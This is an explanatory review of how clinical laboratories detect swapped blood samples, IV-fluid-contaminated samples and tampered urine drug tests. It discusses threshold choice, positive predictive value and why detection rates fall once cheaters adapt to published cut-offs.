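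Setting the threshold by review capacity fixes the workload in advance, as Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro's limits did for single tests. However, the quota stays at five whether a week contains no errors or ten. A weekly ranking also comes too late to hold back any results, because doctors have already received them.

To hold a result before release, a laboratory needs a fixed threshold to apply to each sample as it arrives. Farrell and colleagues proposed two thresholds. The lower one keeps the PPV just over 10% and is meant for transfusion departments, where a missed swap is most dangerous. The higher one is meant for busy haematology laboratories. It flags only 4 samples in 10,000, with a PPV of 60%, and finds three quarters of the errors that the lower one finds.

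Farrell concedes that these thresholds rest on little data. The figures for the higher threshold imply about 15 flags in 38,187 results, 9 of them correct, so a 95% confidence interval for the PPV runs from roughly 36% to 80%. The threshold will probably also do somewhat worse on new samples if the team chose it after seeing which samples were mislabelled.

The trial's detection rate is also unknown, because nobody tested the other 38,077 samples. Sürmeli and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.17 samples in every 1,000 are mislabelled and go undetected. At that rate, the Sydney data would contain about 121 hidden errors, and a perfect ranking would have filled all 110 places with mislabelled samples. Either the Sydney hospital had far fewer errors than that, or the model ranked many mislabelled samples below sound ones. The error rate matters a great deal when deciding whether to install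 such a model. At Farrell's base rate, a model with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate has a PPV of 3%, but at the total error rate that Sürmeli and colleagues cite, 4.32 per 1,000, its PPV is 30%.

Farrell's IT department told him that connecting the model to the laboratory's software so it could work in real time would be slow and expensive. He doesn't know how much retraining the model would need in another hospital.

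### Choosing a threshold for a rare error

Graham and Master (2025), in *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood*, applied the same approach at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Swaps are harder to detect in children because a newborn's blood can change a lot in a few days. The model covers only inpatients who had another blood count in the previous seven days. As in the other studies, half of the training samples were swaps, but they then tested the model on data where swaps were as rare as published estimates suggest.

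A model trained on half swaps and half sound samples gives probabilities that are far too high for real use. Suppose that its output p is accurate for the training data. By Bayes' theorem, at a base rate b,

odds of a real swap = p / (1 − p) × b / (1 − b)

If 1 sample in 3,500 is swapped, an output of 95% means the chance of a swap is about 0.5%, and an output of 99% means it is about 2.8%. The output has to be 99.89% for the chance to reach 20%.

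Graham therefore tried a series of very high thresholds on about 11,000 samples that contained three simulated swaps. At 0.95, the model raised 61 false alarms and had a PPV of 5%. At 0.99, the PPV was just under 9%, and at a still higher threshold it reached about 21% with all three swaps caught. Above that threshold, the model missed one. These results are encouraging, but with so few swaps, catching all three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%.

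The team aimed for 20% because clinicians said they would need roughly that share of alerts to be genuine. After a false alarm, staff may have to repeat the test, which delays other patients' samples, and phone the doctor to ask whether they ordered it. Clinicians may also start to ignore the alerts, as Karger's technicians did. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report that the PPV in the published study ranged from 0.01 to 0.67, depending on the threshold, for blood counts that break down the white cells by type, and from 0.01 to 0.75 for those that don't. A PPV is therefore of little use in judging such a model unless its threshold is also given.

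To test whether the model detected real errors as well as simulated ones, the team ran it on past records from before and after the hospital introduced bedside barcode scanning. The model predicted swaps at about the published rate for the period before scanning, and none for the period after. With more data, the later rate turned out to be low but not zero. Scanning should prevent swaps without changing how much patients' blood varies, so the drop is good evidence that many of the earlier flags were real. It isn't conclusive, because a new instrument or a different mix of patients could also change the number of flags.

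The same result weakens the case for using the model at that hospital. The 21% PPV is based on the error rate from before scanning. If scanning made swaps 4.5 times rarer, as it did in the Taiwanese emergency department, the PPV at that threshold would fall to about 6%. Master replies that a swap can do so much harm that several safeguards are worthwhile, and that many hospitals can't yet afford scanning. Scanning also depends on staff using it properly. In Dunbar and Kaufman's international series of real mix-ups, summarised in IVTeam's *wrong blood in tube error*, staff had skipped or misused an available electronic identification system in 43 cases.

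### When staff review the model's predictions

It seems sensible to have an experienced technician check a model's predictions before anyone acts on them. An earlier experiment by Farrell, *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence* (2021), tested this with a neural network trained on simulated swaps in a panel of salts and kidney tests. Fifty-one laboratory workers each reviewed ten sets of results, about half of them swapped. They saw the patient's age and sex, the current and previous results, and the model's prediction with its confidence, then made the final decision. Farrell had told them the model was right about 92% of the time.

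| | Model alone | Staff with the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 81.2% |
| Detection rate | 90.6% | 73.7% |
| False alarm rate | 5.5% | 11.4% |

The model was wrong on 38 of the 510 sets, and staff corrected 8 of those errors. Judging from the accuracy figures, staff also overturned about 66 correct predictions. Their final accuracy was not significantly better than the 77.8% that unaided staff achieved in *Identifying mislabelled samples*, where even a simple decision tree reached 86.5%.

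*Explainability does not improve biochemistry staff trust in artificial intelligence-based decision support* (2022) compared volunteers who received explanations along with the model's predictions to volunteers who received the predictions alone. Across 1,590 sets of results, the two groups agreed with the model about equally often (83.3% and 81.8%) and were equally accurate.

Farrell concludes that it is probably best to let such models flag results on their own. The experiment supports this for the narrow task it tested, but the setting was artificial. Volunteers had no training with the model, and some may have treated the exercise as a contest against it. They also had less information than they would at work, where they could check the label or phone the ward. Half of the samples were swaps, whereas almost none are in a real laboratory.

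That last limitation matters most for deciding what a reviewer should do. The volunteers had only the same numbers as the model, and the model judged them better. In the Sydney trial, staff tested the blood group instead, which gave them information the model didn't have. Human review is much more likely to improve on a model's flag if it brings in new evidence.

### What simulated swaps leave out

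Real swaps don't happen between random pairs of patients. The UK's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch investigated a case in which samples from two patients in a maternity unit all carried the first patient's details. Laboratory staff noticed because one set had arrived with the second patient's request form. Two patients in one maternity unit may have much more similar blood than two people picked from a whole hospital, so tests on random swaps may overstate how well a model detects real ones. Matching patients by ward and time should reduce this problem, but Sürmeli and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how much the simulation method affects the results.

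The supposedly sound examples can also include real swaps that nobody noticed, which the model learns to treat as normal. Sürmeli and colleagues assumed their training data contained no such swaps, though they acknowledge this is unlikely. They suggest using an outlier detector to remove suspicious pairs before training. But that could also remove pairs from very sick patients whose results really did change, leaving the model less prepared for such patients.

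Some studies leave out patients of this kind. Sürmeli and colleagues excluded samples taken after transfusions, which were a common cause of delta check alerts in the Q-Probes study. Zhou and colleagues removed extreme values and everyone younger than 14 or older than 60. A working laboratory still receives samples from these patients, so its false alarm rate will probably be higher than in the studies.

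Checking a model's flags in daily use is harder than scoring it on simulated swaps. Sürmeli and colleagues point out that a doctor may not be able to say whether a change makes clinical sense, and that the laboratory may have thrown away the earlier sample, which rules out comparing blood groups. Other tests from the same visit may not help, because staff might have filled only one of several tubes with the wrong patient's blood.

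Finally, many samples have no recent sample to be compared with. After all the exclusions in the German study, only about 357,000 of the original 799,721 samples had another from the same patient within the previous month. The detector could not check the rest, which made up more than half of the total.

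## Blood samples contaminated with intravenous fluid

A swapped tube contains someone else's blood, so its results can differ from the patient's previous ones in any direction. Contamination with intravenous (IV) fluid changes results more predictably. Fluid gets into the tube when someone draws blood from a catheter through which fluid is running, or from a vein just downstream of one. Hospitals use a few common fluids of known composition, so we can calculate how each will change the results. Contamination is still hard to detect, because a little fluid makes a healthy person's results look like those of someone slightly ill.

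### What 10% saline does to a sample

Spies and Farnsworth (2024), in *Impact and frequency of IV fluid contamination on basic metabolic panel results*, simulated contamination by mathematically mixing real patients' results with the composition of a fluid. If m is the fluid's share of the sample (the mixture ratio), P the patient's true concentration and F the fluid's, then

measured value = (1 − m) × P + m × F

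Suppose a patient has a sodium of 140 mmol/L and a calcium of 9.4 mg/dL. Normal saline contains 154 mmol/L of sodium and no calcium. If saline makes up 10% of the sample, the measured sodium is 0.9 × 140 + 0.1 × 154 = 141.4, and the measured calcium is 0.9 × 9.4 = 8.5. The table shows the same calculation for other tests and for two other fluids. *Intravenous fluid-induced specimen contamination and detection strategies in clinical laboratories* (2025), a review by Shean, Maucione and Spies, gives the compositions of those two fluids.

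| Test | Patient | 10% saline | 10% lactated Ringer's | 10% dextrose solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 140 | 141.4 | 139 | 126 |
| Chloride (mmol/L) | 103 | 108.1 | 103.6 | 92.7 |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Bicarbonate (mmol/L) | 25 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Calcium (mg/dL) | 9.4 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 100 | 90 | 90 | 590 |

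When intravenous fluid makes up 10% of the liquid being measured, the concentration of anything the fluid lacks falls by 10%. Saline barely changes sodium, because its sodium concentration is close to that of blood, but it raises chloride. Lactated Ringer's solution resembles blood more closely and is harder to detect. A 5% dextrose solution contains 5,000 mg/dL of glucose, so a very small amount causes a large error. In an example from ADLM, a professional association for laboratory medicine, a single drop in 1 ml of blood gives a glucose reading of 644 mg/dL. The drop is 7% of the mixture, but it mixes with the plasma, not the red cells, so it makes up 11% of the liquid that the instrument measures.

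Spies and Farnsworth applied the formula to 928,742 metabolic panels, which contain the tests in the table plus urea nitrogen. If saline had made up 10% of each sample, 51% of calcium results and 21% of potassium results would have fallen into the wrong category (normal, abnormal or critical). Contamination can also hide a problem, as 6.7% of high potassium results would have looked normal. If dextrose solution had made up the 10% instead, every glucose result would have been critical.

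They also estimated how heavy the contamination was in samples that their laboratory's staff had caught. The median mixture ratio was 18% for fluids with dextrose and 24% for other fluids. This suggests that staff miss most lighter contamination, but doesn't prove it, because nobody had counted the samples that staff missed.

### Implausible results and discoloured serum

The simplest defence is a fixed plausibility limit, which holds back any result that a living patient is very unlikely to have. *Spurious life-threatening hypermagnesemia caused by a preanalytical error* (2026) describes an intensive care patient whose first sample had critically low sodium, potassium and chloride and extremely high magnesium. The laboratory repeated the measurement, phoned the ward to ask about the sampling site and any infusions, and recommended drawing a new sample immediately.

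Plausibility limits have to be wide because very sick patients have extreme results. Suppose a laboratory holds any potassium result below 2.0 mmol/L for review. If a patient's true potassium is 4.0 mmol/L, saline would have to make up more than half the sample before the rule flagged it.

Laboratories also look for combinations that are implausible together. A common one uses the anion gap:

anion gap = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate

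The gap is normally positive because blood contains other negatively charged substances that the panel doesn't measure. Shean and colleagues give an example rule that flags a chloride above 110 with a negative gap. Saline contamination wouldn't trigger this rule for the patient in the table, whose gap is 12. Saline contains equal amounts of sodium and chloride, so its gap is zero, and mixing it with the patient's blood brings the gap closer to zero but never below it. Some fluids with added potassium chloride can make the gap negative because they contain more chloride than sodium. One in Shean and colleagues' list has 77 mmol/L of sodium and 97 of chloride, and it would have to make up more than 37.5% of this patient's sample to do so.

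The instrument measures how much light the serum absorbs and uses this to calculate three indices, for haemolysis (burst red cells), icterus (bile pigment) and lipaemia (fat). Each test has its own limits for these indices, because the same interference affects some tests more than others. For example, a sample with many burst red cells may be useless for potassium but still acceptable for sodium.

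Some laboratories still grade serum partly by eye, and software can do this from photographs. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report that a model by Chen and colleagues, tested on 21,000 samples, was 97% accurate for haemolysis and lipaemia and 93% for icterus. These checks need no earlier result from the patient, which is a great advantage. But saline is clear and colourless, so it doesn't raise the haemolysis, lipaemia or icterus index, and it slightly lowers all three by diluting the serum.

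### Baron's rule for false glucose results

A falsely high glucose is especially dangerous because a doctor may respond with insulin, which can kill a patient whose true glucose is normal. Baron, Mermel and colleagues (2012) developed a check for this error in *Detection of preanalytic laboratory testing errors using a statistically guided protocol*. Experts reviewed the records of patients with a glucose above 500 mg/dL (28 mmol/L) and labelled each result as real or false. The team then used an algorithm to find the limits that best separated the two groups. A result was more likely to be false if the patient's average glucose over the past 30 days was below 186 mg/dL, the current glucose was above 663 mg/dL, and the anion gap was below 16.5.

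The anion gap helps because people with diabetes whose glucose is truly extreme often have ketoacids in their blood, which widen the gap. Dextrose solution contains no ketoacids and narrows the gap.

For daily use, the team reduced this to a rule that staff could apply by hand. A sample is suspect if its glucose is above 800 mg/dL (44 mmol/L) and the gap is no more than 15. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* (Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria, 2024) reports that the rule caught 14 of 43 contaminated samples with no false alarms. Those 14 were 74% of the 19 contaminated samples with glucose above 44 mmol/L. Before the rule was introduced, the share caught was 4%, according to Shean and colleagues.

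The rule misses so many contaminated samples mainly because its glucose limit is high. If the patient's true glucose is 100, dextrose solution has to make up 14% of the sample to raise the result to 800. At 10%, the result is 590, which would alarm any doctor but does not trigger the rule. Still, a simple rule that catches a third of these dangerous errors without false alarms is better than most delta checks.

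### Checking the whole panel

Saline contamination does not produce a single extreme result like the very high glucose caused by dextrose, so a check has to combine several small changes. Shean and colleagues describe a study by Patel and colleagues in which the most effective rule for saline combined the proportional changes in chloride and calcium, which move in opposite directions.

*Design of an algorithm for the detection of intravenous fluid contamination* (Rios Campillo, Sanz de Pedro and colleagues, 2023) presents a rule that uses only substances IV fluids don't usually contain, so it works whatever the fluid was. The rule flags a sample if more than 60% of 11 such substances have fallen by more than 20% since the patient's previous sample. Shean and colleagues report that it detects about 64% of contaminated samples and falsely flags about 5% of uncontaminated ones. If 1% of samples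 are contaminated, 11% of the samples it flags are contaminated (the PPV).

Newbigging and colleagues developed rules that flag samples with patterns specific to each fluid, such as high chloride, a low anion gap and a drop in total protein for saline. In six months of use, 92% of flagged samples were contaminated, but the rules flagged only 0.03% to 0.07% of samples in large hospitals. If 1% of those hospitals' samples were contaminated, the rules detected at most about 6% of them.

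These rules require someone to specify the pattern in advance. Farrell, who ran the Sydney trial of swapped tubes, tried to avoid this with multivariate anomaly detection, one of the approaches that Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad review. He trained three models on 127,451 ordinary panels of salts, urea and creatinine. The first fitted a multidimensional bell curve, which amounts to using the Mahalanobis distance. The second, a nearest-neighbour model, measured how far a new panel lay from the most similar training panels. The third, a one-class support vector machine, drew a boundary around most of the training panels. Farrell tuned each model, and a set of conventional limits for single tests, to flag about 5% of results.

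He then added four substances found in blood collection tubes to real samples, using 200 samples for each substance. The nearest-neighbour model and the support vector machine outperformed the single-test limits for all four. The bell-curve model outperformed them for three but not for EDTA, probably because potassium-EDTA raises potassium so much that a limit on potassium alone works well. The experiment did not test IV fluid. A 5% flagging rate would also give laboratories many false alarms. Even if a model caught every contaminated sample and 1% of samples were contaminated, only about one flag in five would be correct.

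In *Automating the Detection of IV Fluid Contamination Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2024), Spies's group mapped metabolic panels with UMAP, a method that reduces each panel to a point on a flat map and is designed to keep similar panels close together. According to Lorde and colleagues, the group trained it on 1.6 million real panels and 54,000 in which they had simulated contamination with ten fluids. Training does not require an expert to label any samples. The group then scored each area of the map by how common simulated contamination was there compared with real results. A laboratory can place a new panel on the map and flag it if it lands in a high-scoring area.

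The map flagged 3 of every 1,000 panels, and experts judged 78 of 100 consecutive flags to be correct. The laboratory's usual procedures had missed 58 of those 78. But Shean and colleagues report that when Spies's group simulated 10% saline contamination, the map flagged only 3% of the samples. It missed the rest because results like those in the saline column of the table above could easily belong to an uncontaminated sample from a patient with slightly low calcium, and the map would place them among such samples.

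The group then combined several models trained on particular fluids in *Prospective and External Validation of an Ensemble Learning Approach* (2025). The detection rate was 86% and the false alarm rate 0.7% on the group's own data, and 100% and 2.0% on data from elsewhere. The PPV, the share of flags that were correct, was about 65% on the group's own data but only about 15% on the outside data, mainly because contamination was about a quarter as common there. We calculated these PPVs from the Matthews correlation coefficient, a summary score in the abstract that depends on the PPV.

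### Nobody knows the true rate

According to Shean and colleagues, laboratories in an international programme reported contamination in 0.01% of samples on average, while some experts estimate about 1%. In one year of use, the combined models flagged 2.5% of panels, while the hospital's ordinary procedures found contamination in 0.1%. Some of the models' extra flags are surely false alarms, and others are mild contamination that reviewers missed. No reference test can distinguish the two, so researchers usually treat expert opinion as the truth.

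Experts are not very good at recognizing contaminated samples. In 2023, Spies and colleagues showed metabolic panels to eight healthcare workers and to the language model GPT-4, and asked which ones were contaminated. Some of the panels had simulated contamination with 10% or 25% saline, with or without dextrose. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy on the saline panels was 73% to 80% for the healthcare workers and 57% to 71% for GPT-4. The participants' confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

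The GPT-4 result is out of date because current language models are far more capable, though Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, who searched the literature up to August 2026, still cite this test for the task. The staff result is still useful, because if trained people misjudge about a quarter of such panels, a model that disagrees with expert labels is not necessarily wrong.

### Transfusions after diluted blood counts

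Blood counts provide the best evidence of what happens when doctors act on contaminated samples. IV fluid contains no blood cells, so if any type of it makes up 10% of a sample, the haemoglobin, platelet and white cell results will each be 10% too low. Doctors often transfuse red cells when haemoglobin falls below 7 g/dL. If the sample is 13% fluid, any true haemoglobin between 7.0 and 8.0 g/dL will appear to be below that limit.

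*Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts* (Maucione, McLamb and colleagues, 2026) looked for contaminated samples at the University of Utah and Washington University in St. Louis. Its models examine three consecutive blood counts from the same patient, each within 48 hours of the next. In a contaminated sample, all three measures should fall together, then recover in the next sample if it is drawn properly.

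The team trained a separate model for each institution on counts from 2021 to 2023, using about 278,000 sets of three consecutive counts in Utah and 946,000 in St. Louis. They diluted the middle count mathematically in a random half of the sets, after checking the calculation against samples diluted in the laboratory. The amounts of fluid followed the range found in real contamination. The models received the current values, the changes from the previous count and to the next one, and a few variables summarizing how measures fall and rise together.

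The models were almost perfect on simulated contamination. For the harder test, experts reviewed patients' records to label 1,000 randomly chosen sets from each institution. The team set the threshold so that at least 80% of flags would be correct. The first three rows below are calculated from the published rates and the shares of contaminated samples in AABB's *Machine Learning May Help Spot Contaminated Blood Counts* (2025), a conference report from a transfusion medicine association.

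| | Utah | Washington University |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated according to experts, out of 1,000 | 53 | 37 |
| Flagged by the model | 26 | 16 |
| Flagged correctly | 21 | 13 |
| Detection rate | 40% | 35% |
| PPV | 81% | 81% |

The models therefore missed 56 of 90 contaminated samples. The PPV is uncertain because it was calculated from 42 flags, 34 of them correct, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 90%. As with Farrell's thresholds, it may also be lower on new samples.

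Maucione and colleagues then ran the models on all suitable counts from 2024. The models flagged 2.0% in Utah and 2.3% in St. Louis, and the researchers concluded that about 2% of inpatient counts with both neighbours are contaminated. Because the models miss most contaminated samples, correcting for misses and false alarms raises the estimate to 4% to 5%, which is close to what the experts found. The laboratories had reported all the flagged results without a warning. The typical flagged sample contained 13% to 14% fluid, less than most of the samples that staff caught in Spies and Farnsworth's study.

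Metabolic panels provided a partly independent check. In St. Louis, 4,143 of the flagged counts with at least 10% fluid had a panel drawn within five minutes, and 82% of those panels also showed contamination, compared with the 2.5% of panels that the group's combined models flagged in general. This doesn't exclude every other explanation, because a large infusion also dilutes the blood inside the patient, which would affect both tubes.

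The team called a transfusion potentially unnecessary if it followed a flagged blood count and haemoglobin afterwards was above 8 g/dL and higher than in both earlier samples, which makes real bleeding less likely. This applied to 686 transfusions in Utah and 1,690 in St. Louis, or 9% and 6% of those with the required blood counts. Maucione and colleagues cite a median American price of about $210 a unit, so 2,376 units would cost about $500,000. They also cite a rate of one or two reactions per 1,000 transfusions, which implies roughly two to five reactions, from mild to life-threatening.

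These estimates come from records, and nobody asked the doctors why they ordered the blood. Maucione and colleagues report that chart review agreed with the label in 158 of 165 cases (96%), but this figure probably overstates the method's accuracy. The number of cases, 165, is the same as the number of flagged samples that experts had also judged to be contaminated. In the sets that included a transfusion, experts disagreed with nearly half of the models' flags, and the 96% seems to exclude those disputed cases. A separate review of 1,000 transfusions at each institution gives the overall estimate better support. According to AABB, experts in that review judged 8.1% and 7.6% of the transfusions to be potentially unnecessary. Acting on diluted samples therefore appears to cause a measurable amount of unnecessary treatment.

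The models can't prevent that treatment, because they need the next blood count to see whether the results recover, and the doctor may already have given the blood by then. The models also need a previous count. Only 38% of counts in Utah and 46% in St. Louis had both an earlier and a later count, and requiring both probably excludes most outpatients.

For now, Maucione and colleagues suggest using the models to measure how common the problem is and to show where staff need better training in drawing blood. They want to develop a version that works without the next blood count. This would be harder because a drop in haemoglobin with no recovery yet could also mean that the patient is bleeding. They propose running this version silently at first and confirming its flags with another test on the same sample. For example, if the suspected fluid contains dextrose, an extremely high glucose result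 would confirm contamination without waiting for a new sample.

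## Urine samples altered to defeat a drug test

Some people who take a workplace drug test deliberately tamper with their urine sample because they may lose a job if the laboratory finds a drug in it. They usually fill the cup in private, where they can dilute the sample, add a chemical that interferes with the test, or substitute a liquid that isn't their own urine. Laboratories therefore run a set of input checks, called specimen validity testing, before they trust a drug result.

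The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first published rules for testing federal employees' urine in 1988. It added validity testing in 2004 because donors were cheating, according to the National Laboratory Certification Program's *An Introduction to Specimen Validity Testing in Workplace Drug Testing* (2025). The current cut-offs come from HHS's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2023), which took effect in February 2024. Federal agencies test about 275,000 urine samples a year, and many more come from truck drivers, pilots and other workers the government requires to be tested.

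### From the cup to the laboratory

The collector must measure the sample's temperature within four minutes, and it should be between 32 and 38 °C. Urine leaves the body at about 37 °C, so a colder or hotter liquid may have come from somewhere else. If the temperature is out of range, the donor has to give another sample while someone watches, and the collector sends both to the laboratory. Collectors also dye the toilet water blue, secure the taps and ask donors to empty their pockets. They divide each sample between two bottles so a second laboratory can check a disputed result.

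The laboratory measures creatinine in every sample. The body excretes this waste product of muscle at a fairly steady rate, so a low concentration suggests that the urine is very watery or isn't urine at all. The normal range starts at 20 mg/dL for both sexes and extends to 320 for men but only 275 for women. If creatinine is below 20 mg/dL, the laboratory also measures specific gravity, the density of the sample divided by that of water. Dissolved salts and waste products raise the specific gravity of urine above 1.

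Laboratories also measure every sample's pH, or acidity, and run at least one test for oxidants. Normal urine has a pH of 4.5 to 9. Far outside that range, some drugs break down and the drug tests may not work properly. Oxidants can destroy the drug or the antibodies that the test relies on. Laboratories usually calibrate the general oxidant test with nitrite, which normal urine contains in small amounts. The cut-off is well above those amounts but below the levels found in tampered samples.

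These cut-offs, like the plausibility limits for blood tests, mark values that a living body is unlikely to produce. The table lists the main cut-offs.

| Category | Main criteria | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| Dilute | Creatinine from 2 to below 20 mg/dL, and specific gravity between 1.0010 and 1.0030 | The laboratory reports this alongside the drug result, and the donor gives a new sample |
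| Substituted | Creatinine below 2, and specific gravity at most 1.0010 or at least 1.0200 | A medical review officer looks for a legitimate explanation |
| Adulterated | pH below 4 or at least 11, nitrite of at least 500 µg/mL, or another confirmed adulterant | A medical review officer looks for a legitimate explanation |
| Invalid | Creatinine and specific gravity that contradict each other, pH from 4 to below 4.5 or from 9 to below 11, nitrite of at least 200 but not confirmed at 500, or interference with the drug test | Without a medical explanation, the donor gives a new sample under observation |

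A hospital that doubts a blood sample can draw another with little harm to the patient. But when a laboratory reports a urine sample as substituted or adulterated, the medical review officer can record a refusal to test, and a federal employee may be dismissed for it. HHS therefore reserves these two categories for extreme values and requires the laboratory to repeat the measurement on a second portion of the urine. For nitrite and most other adulterants, the second measurement must use a different method.

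Values that are abnormal but less extreme make a sample invalid, which the National Laboratory Certification Program says is never proof of cheating. Few laboratories maintain the second methods for confirming oxidants. Most repeat the general oxidant test and report the sample as invalid, so a sample's category can depend on the laboratory's equipment as well as on what the urine contains.

### One sample through the rules

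Suppose a donor's urine normally has a creatinine of 100 mg/dL and a specific gravity of 1.018. On a hot day the donor drinks enough water to make the urine 8.3 times as dilute. Creatinine falls to 100 / 8.3 = 12 mg/dL. The part of the specific gravity above 1 falls from 0.018 to about 0.0022, so the specific gravity is about 1.0022. The sample arrives at 35 °C with a pH of 6.8 and no oxidants.

The collector accepts the sample's temperature. The laboratory finds creatinine below 20 mg/dL, measures the specific gravity, and classifies the sample as dilute. If it finds no drugs, it reports the sample as negative and dilute. The water would have cut the concentration of any drug to about an eighth of its original level. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the donor took no drugs, so the donor will probably have to give another sample.

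If the specific gravity had been 1.0005 with the same creatinine, the sample would be invalid, because water that lowered the density that far should have lowered the creatinine further. A creatinine of 1.5 with a specific gravity of 1.0022 would also be invalid. With both low values, 1.5 and 1.0005, the sample would be classified as substituted. This donor would have to dilute the urine more than 50-fold to get creatinine below 2. The upper limit for specific gravity detects dense liquids with almost no creatinine, such as fruit juice.

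### How often samples fail

Quest Diagnostics, a commercial laboratory company, published the largest recent figures in *Workforce Drug Test Cheating Surged in 2023* (2024), based on nearly 9.8 million tests.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted, general workforce | 0.015% | 0.11% |
| Invalid, general workforce | 0.31% | 0.45% |
| Substituted, safety-sensitive workers | 0.017% | 0.08% |
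| Invalid, safety-sensitive workers | 0.30% | 0.41% |

Quest Diagnostics interprets the increases as a surge in cheating. That is plausible for substituted samples, which became about seven times as common in the general workforce in a single year. But the laboratory counts only the substitutes it catches, so if a popular substitute had started to fail the creatinine limit, the count would have risen even without more cheating. The rise in invalid samples is even harder to interpret, because illness or poor storage can also make a sample invalid.

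Wissenbach and Steuer (2023), in *Advances in testing for sample manipulation in clinical and forensic toxicology*, cite a study by Lin and colleagues of more than 21,000 samples. About 1.0% of workplace samples and 3.8% of court-ordered samples showed signs of manipulation, most often dilution. The study did not test for oxidants.

Simple tests miss many altered samples. In an experiment that Wissenbach and Steuer describe, researchers added household chemicals to urine and checked it with commercial strips designed to detect tampering. The strips showed some sign of tampering in only 5 of 13 samples. Certified laboratories use better methods, but nobody knows what share of real donors' altered samples they detect because, as in the Sydney trial, nobody investigates the samples that pass.

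### Who is wrongly flagged

Drinking a lot of water is the most obvious innocent reason for a dilute sample. People with little muscle are also at greater risk of giving one because they produce less creatinine. The donor in the example could dilute the urine 50-fold before reaching the limit of 2 mg/dL, but someone whose creatinine is normally 20 mg/dL, the bottom of the normal range, would reach it after a tenfold dilution.

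The original limit left even less room for dilution. An early notice from SAMHSA, the HHS agency responsible for the guidelines, describes criteria that treated creatinine of up to 5 mg/dL as a sign of substitution if the specific gravity was also abnormal. HHS and the Department of Transportation (DOT) had drawn on a review of published values for normal urine to set these criteria. A fourfold dilution would lower our second donor's creatinine to 5 mg/dL.

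DOT's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2003) explains that the department had thought people very unlikely to naturally produce urine that met its definition of substituted. Workers could challenge the finding by showing that they naturally produced such urine. Citing its experience and new scientific information, DOT used the same rule to change how review officers reported dilute and substituted samples. The lower creatinine limit protects more innocent people, but a substitute with a creatinine of 3 mg/dL no longer counts as substituted.

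HHS also made the lower pH limit for adulteration stricter by raising it from 3 to 4, according to the Federal Register's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs using Urine* (2017). The new limit is still below the lowest normal value of 4.5. Errors are more likely at the alkaline end, where heat during shipping can raise the pH. The National Laboratory Certification Program reports that samples with a pH of 9 to 9.5 are more common in summer. These samples are invalid under the rules, although the donor may have done nothing wrong.

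The treatment of such donors is still disputed. In September 2026, DOT asked for comments on a petition for extra medical review of workers with abnormal urine or conditions that interfere with giving a sample (Garner-Bunch, *USDOT seeks public input on proposed changes to drug-testing procedures*, 2026).

### How cheating changed after the rules

Adulteration was once the most common way to cheat, according to the National Laboratory Certification Program. After validity testing improved, a review of online discussions found that people mostly wrote about substitution and rarely mentioned adulteration. Online discussions are an imperfect guide to what donors do, but the products on sale have also shifted towards substitution. *Identification of Synthetic Urine*, a 2026 study, notes that synthetic products contain creatinine and partly imitate the colour, pH and specific gravity of human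 urine, all of which collectors and laboratories check. Many of these products pass, and the National Laboratory Certification Program concedes that validity testing rarely detects synthetic urine.

This could not happen with IV fluid. Saline has the same composition whatever rule a laboratory adopts, so a detection rate measured on last year's contaminated samples is a reasonable guide to next year's. Formally, if R is the set of values that a check flags, then

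detection rate = P(x falls in R | the input is faulty)

People who learn which values a drug test flags can alter their urine samples to avoid those values, whereas the values produced by accidental faults don't depend on what the test flags. Once some people adapt, the old detection rate applies only to those who haven't. The same is true of messages written to get past an AI system's filter.

Suppose 1,000 of a million samples are substitutes, and a check flags 90% of the substitutes and 0.1% of the genuine samples. It raises 900 correct flags and 999 false alarms, so 47% of its flags are correct (its positive predictive value, or PPV). Suppose four fifths of the donors whose substitutes would have been flagged then switch to a product the check can't detect. The check now raises 180 correct flags and still raises 999 false alarms. Its detection rate falls to 18% and its PPV to 15%, even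 though the check and the number of substitutes haven't changed.

The laboratory would see only a drop in flagged samples, which could mean that people were cheating less or hiding it better. It would need other evidence to tell which.

Secret cut-offs would slow this adaptation, but they would be hard to defend because a worker accused of substitution can lose their job and needs to know the standard to challenge the accusation. Published limits still catch crude attempts, so the checks remain useful even though they may detect very few careful cheats.

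### New markers and machine learning

Laboratories can respond by testing for something that synthetic urine doesn't imitate. Since 2024, HHS has allowed them to report a sample as substituted if a biomarker, a substance normally present in human urine, is missing or at an implausible concentration. The tests are optional. HHS will publish the approved biomarkers and their cut-offs, so manufacturers of synthetic urine will be able to read them too.

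Researchers are trying to find markers that are harder to copy. *Identification of Synthetic Urine* examines the proportions of heavier and lighter forms of carbon and nitrogen atoms, which can differ between synthetic and human urine. *New Approaches To Identify Urine and Hair Adulteration Attempts in Forensic Toxicology*, a 2025 proof of concept, uses proteins as markers. According to its outlook, a manufacturer might add a protein to defeat a test of total protein, but the product would still lack the variety of proteins in human urine.

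New markers can also raise false alarms. Wissenbach and Steuer report on a test for synthetic urine that caught every product the researchers tried, but also flagged 5.4% of 843 routine samples, mostly ones with low creatinine. If nearly all the flagged samples were genuine urine, the test's false positive rate would be about 5.4%. Where 1% of samples are synthetic, about 16% of flags would then be correct. At the 0.11% rate that Quest Diagnostics found, about 2% would be.

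Machine learning can search for signs of tampering that nobody has specified in advance. Streun and colleagues trained a neural network on 500 urine samples, using 33,448 signals from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that separates molecules by mass. The network classified 95.4% of another 202 samples correctly. In cross-validation on the training samples, it detected 88.9% of adulterated samples and falsely flagged 8% of unadulterated ones. At those rates, if 1% of samples were adulterated, about 10% of flagged samples would be adulterated.

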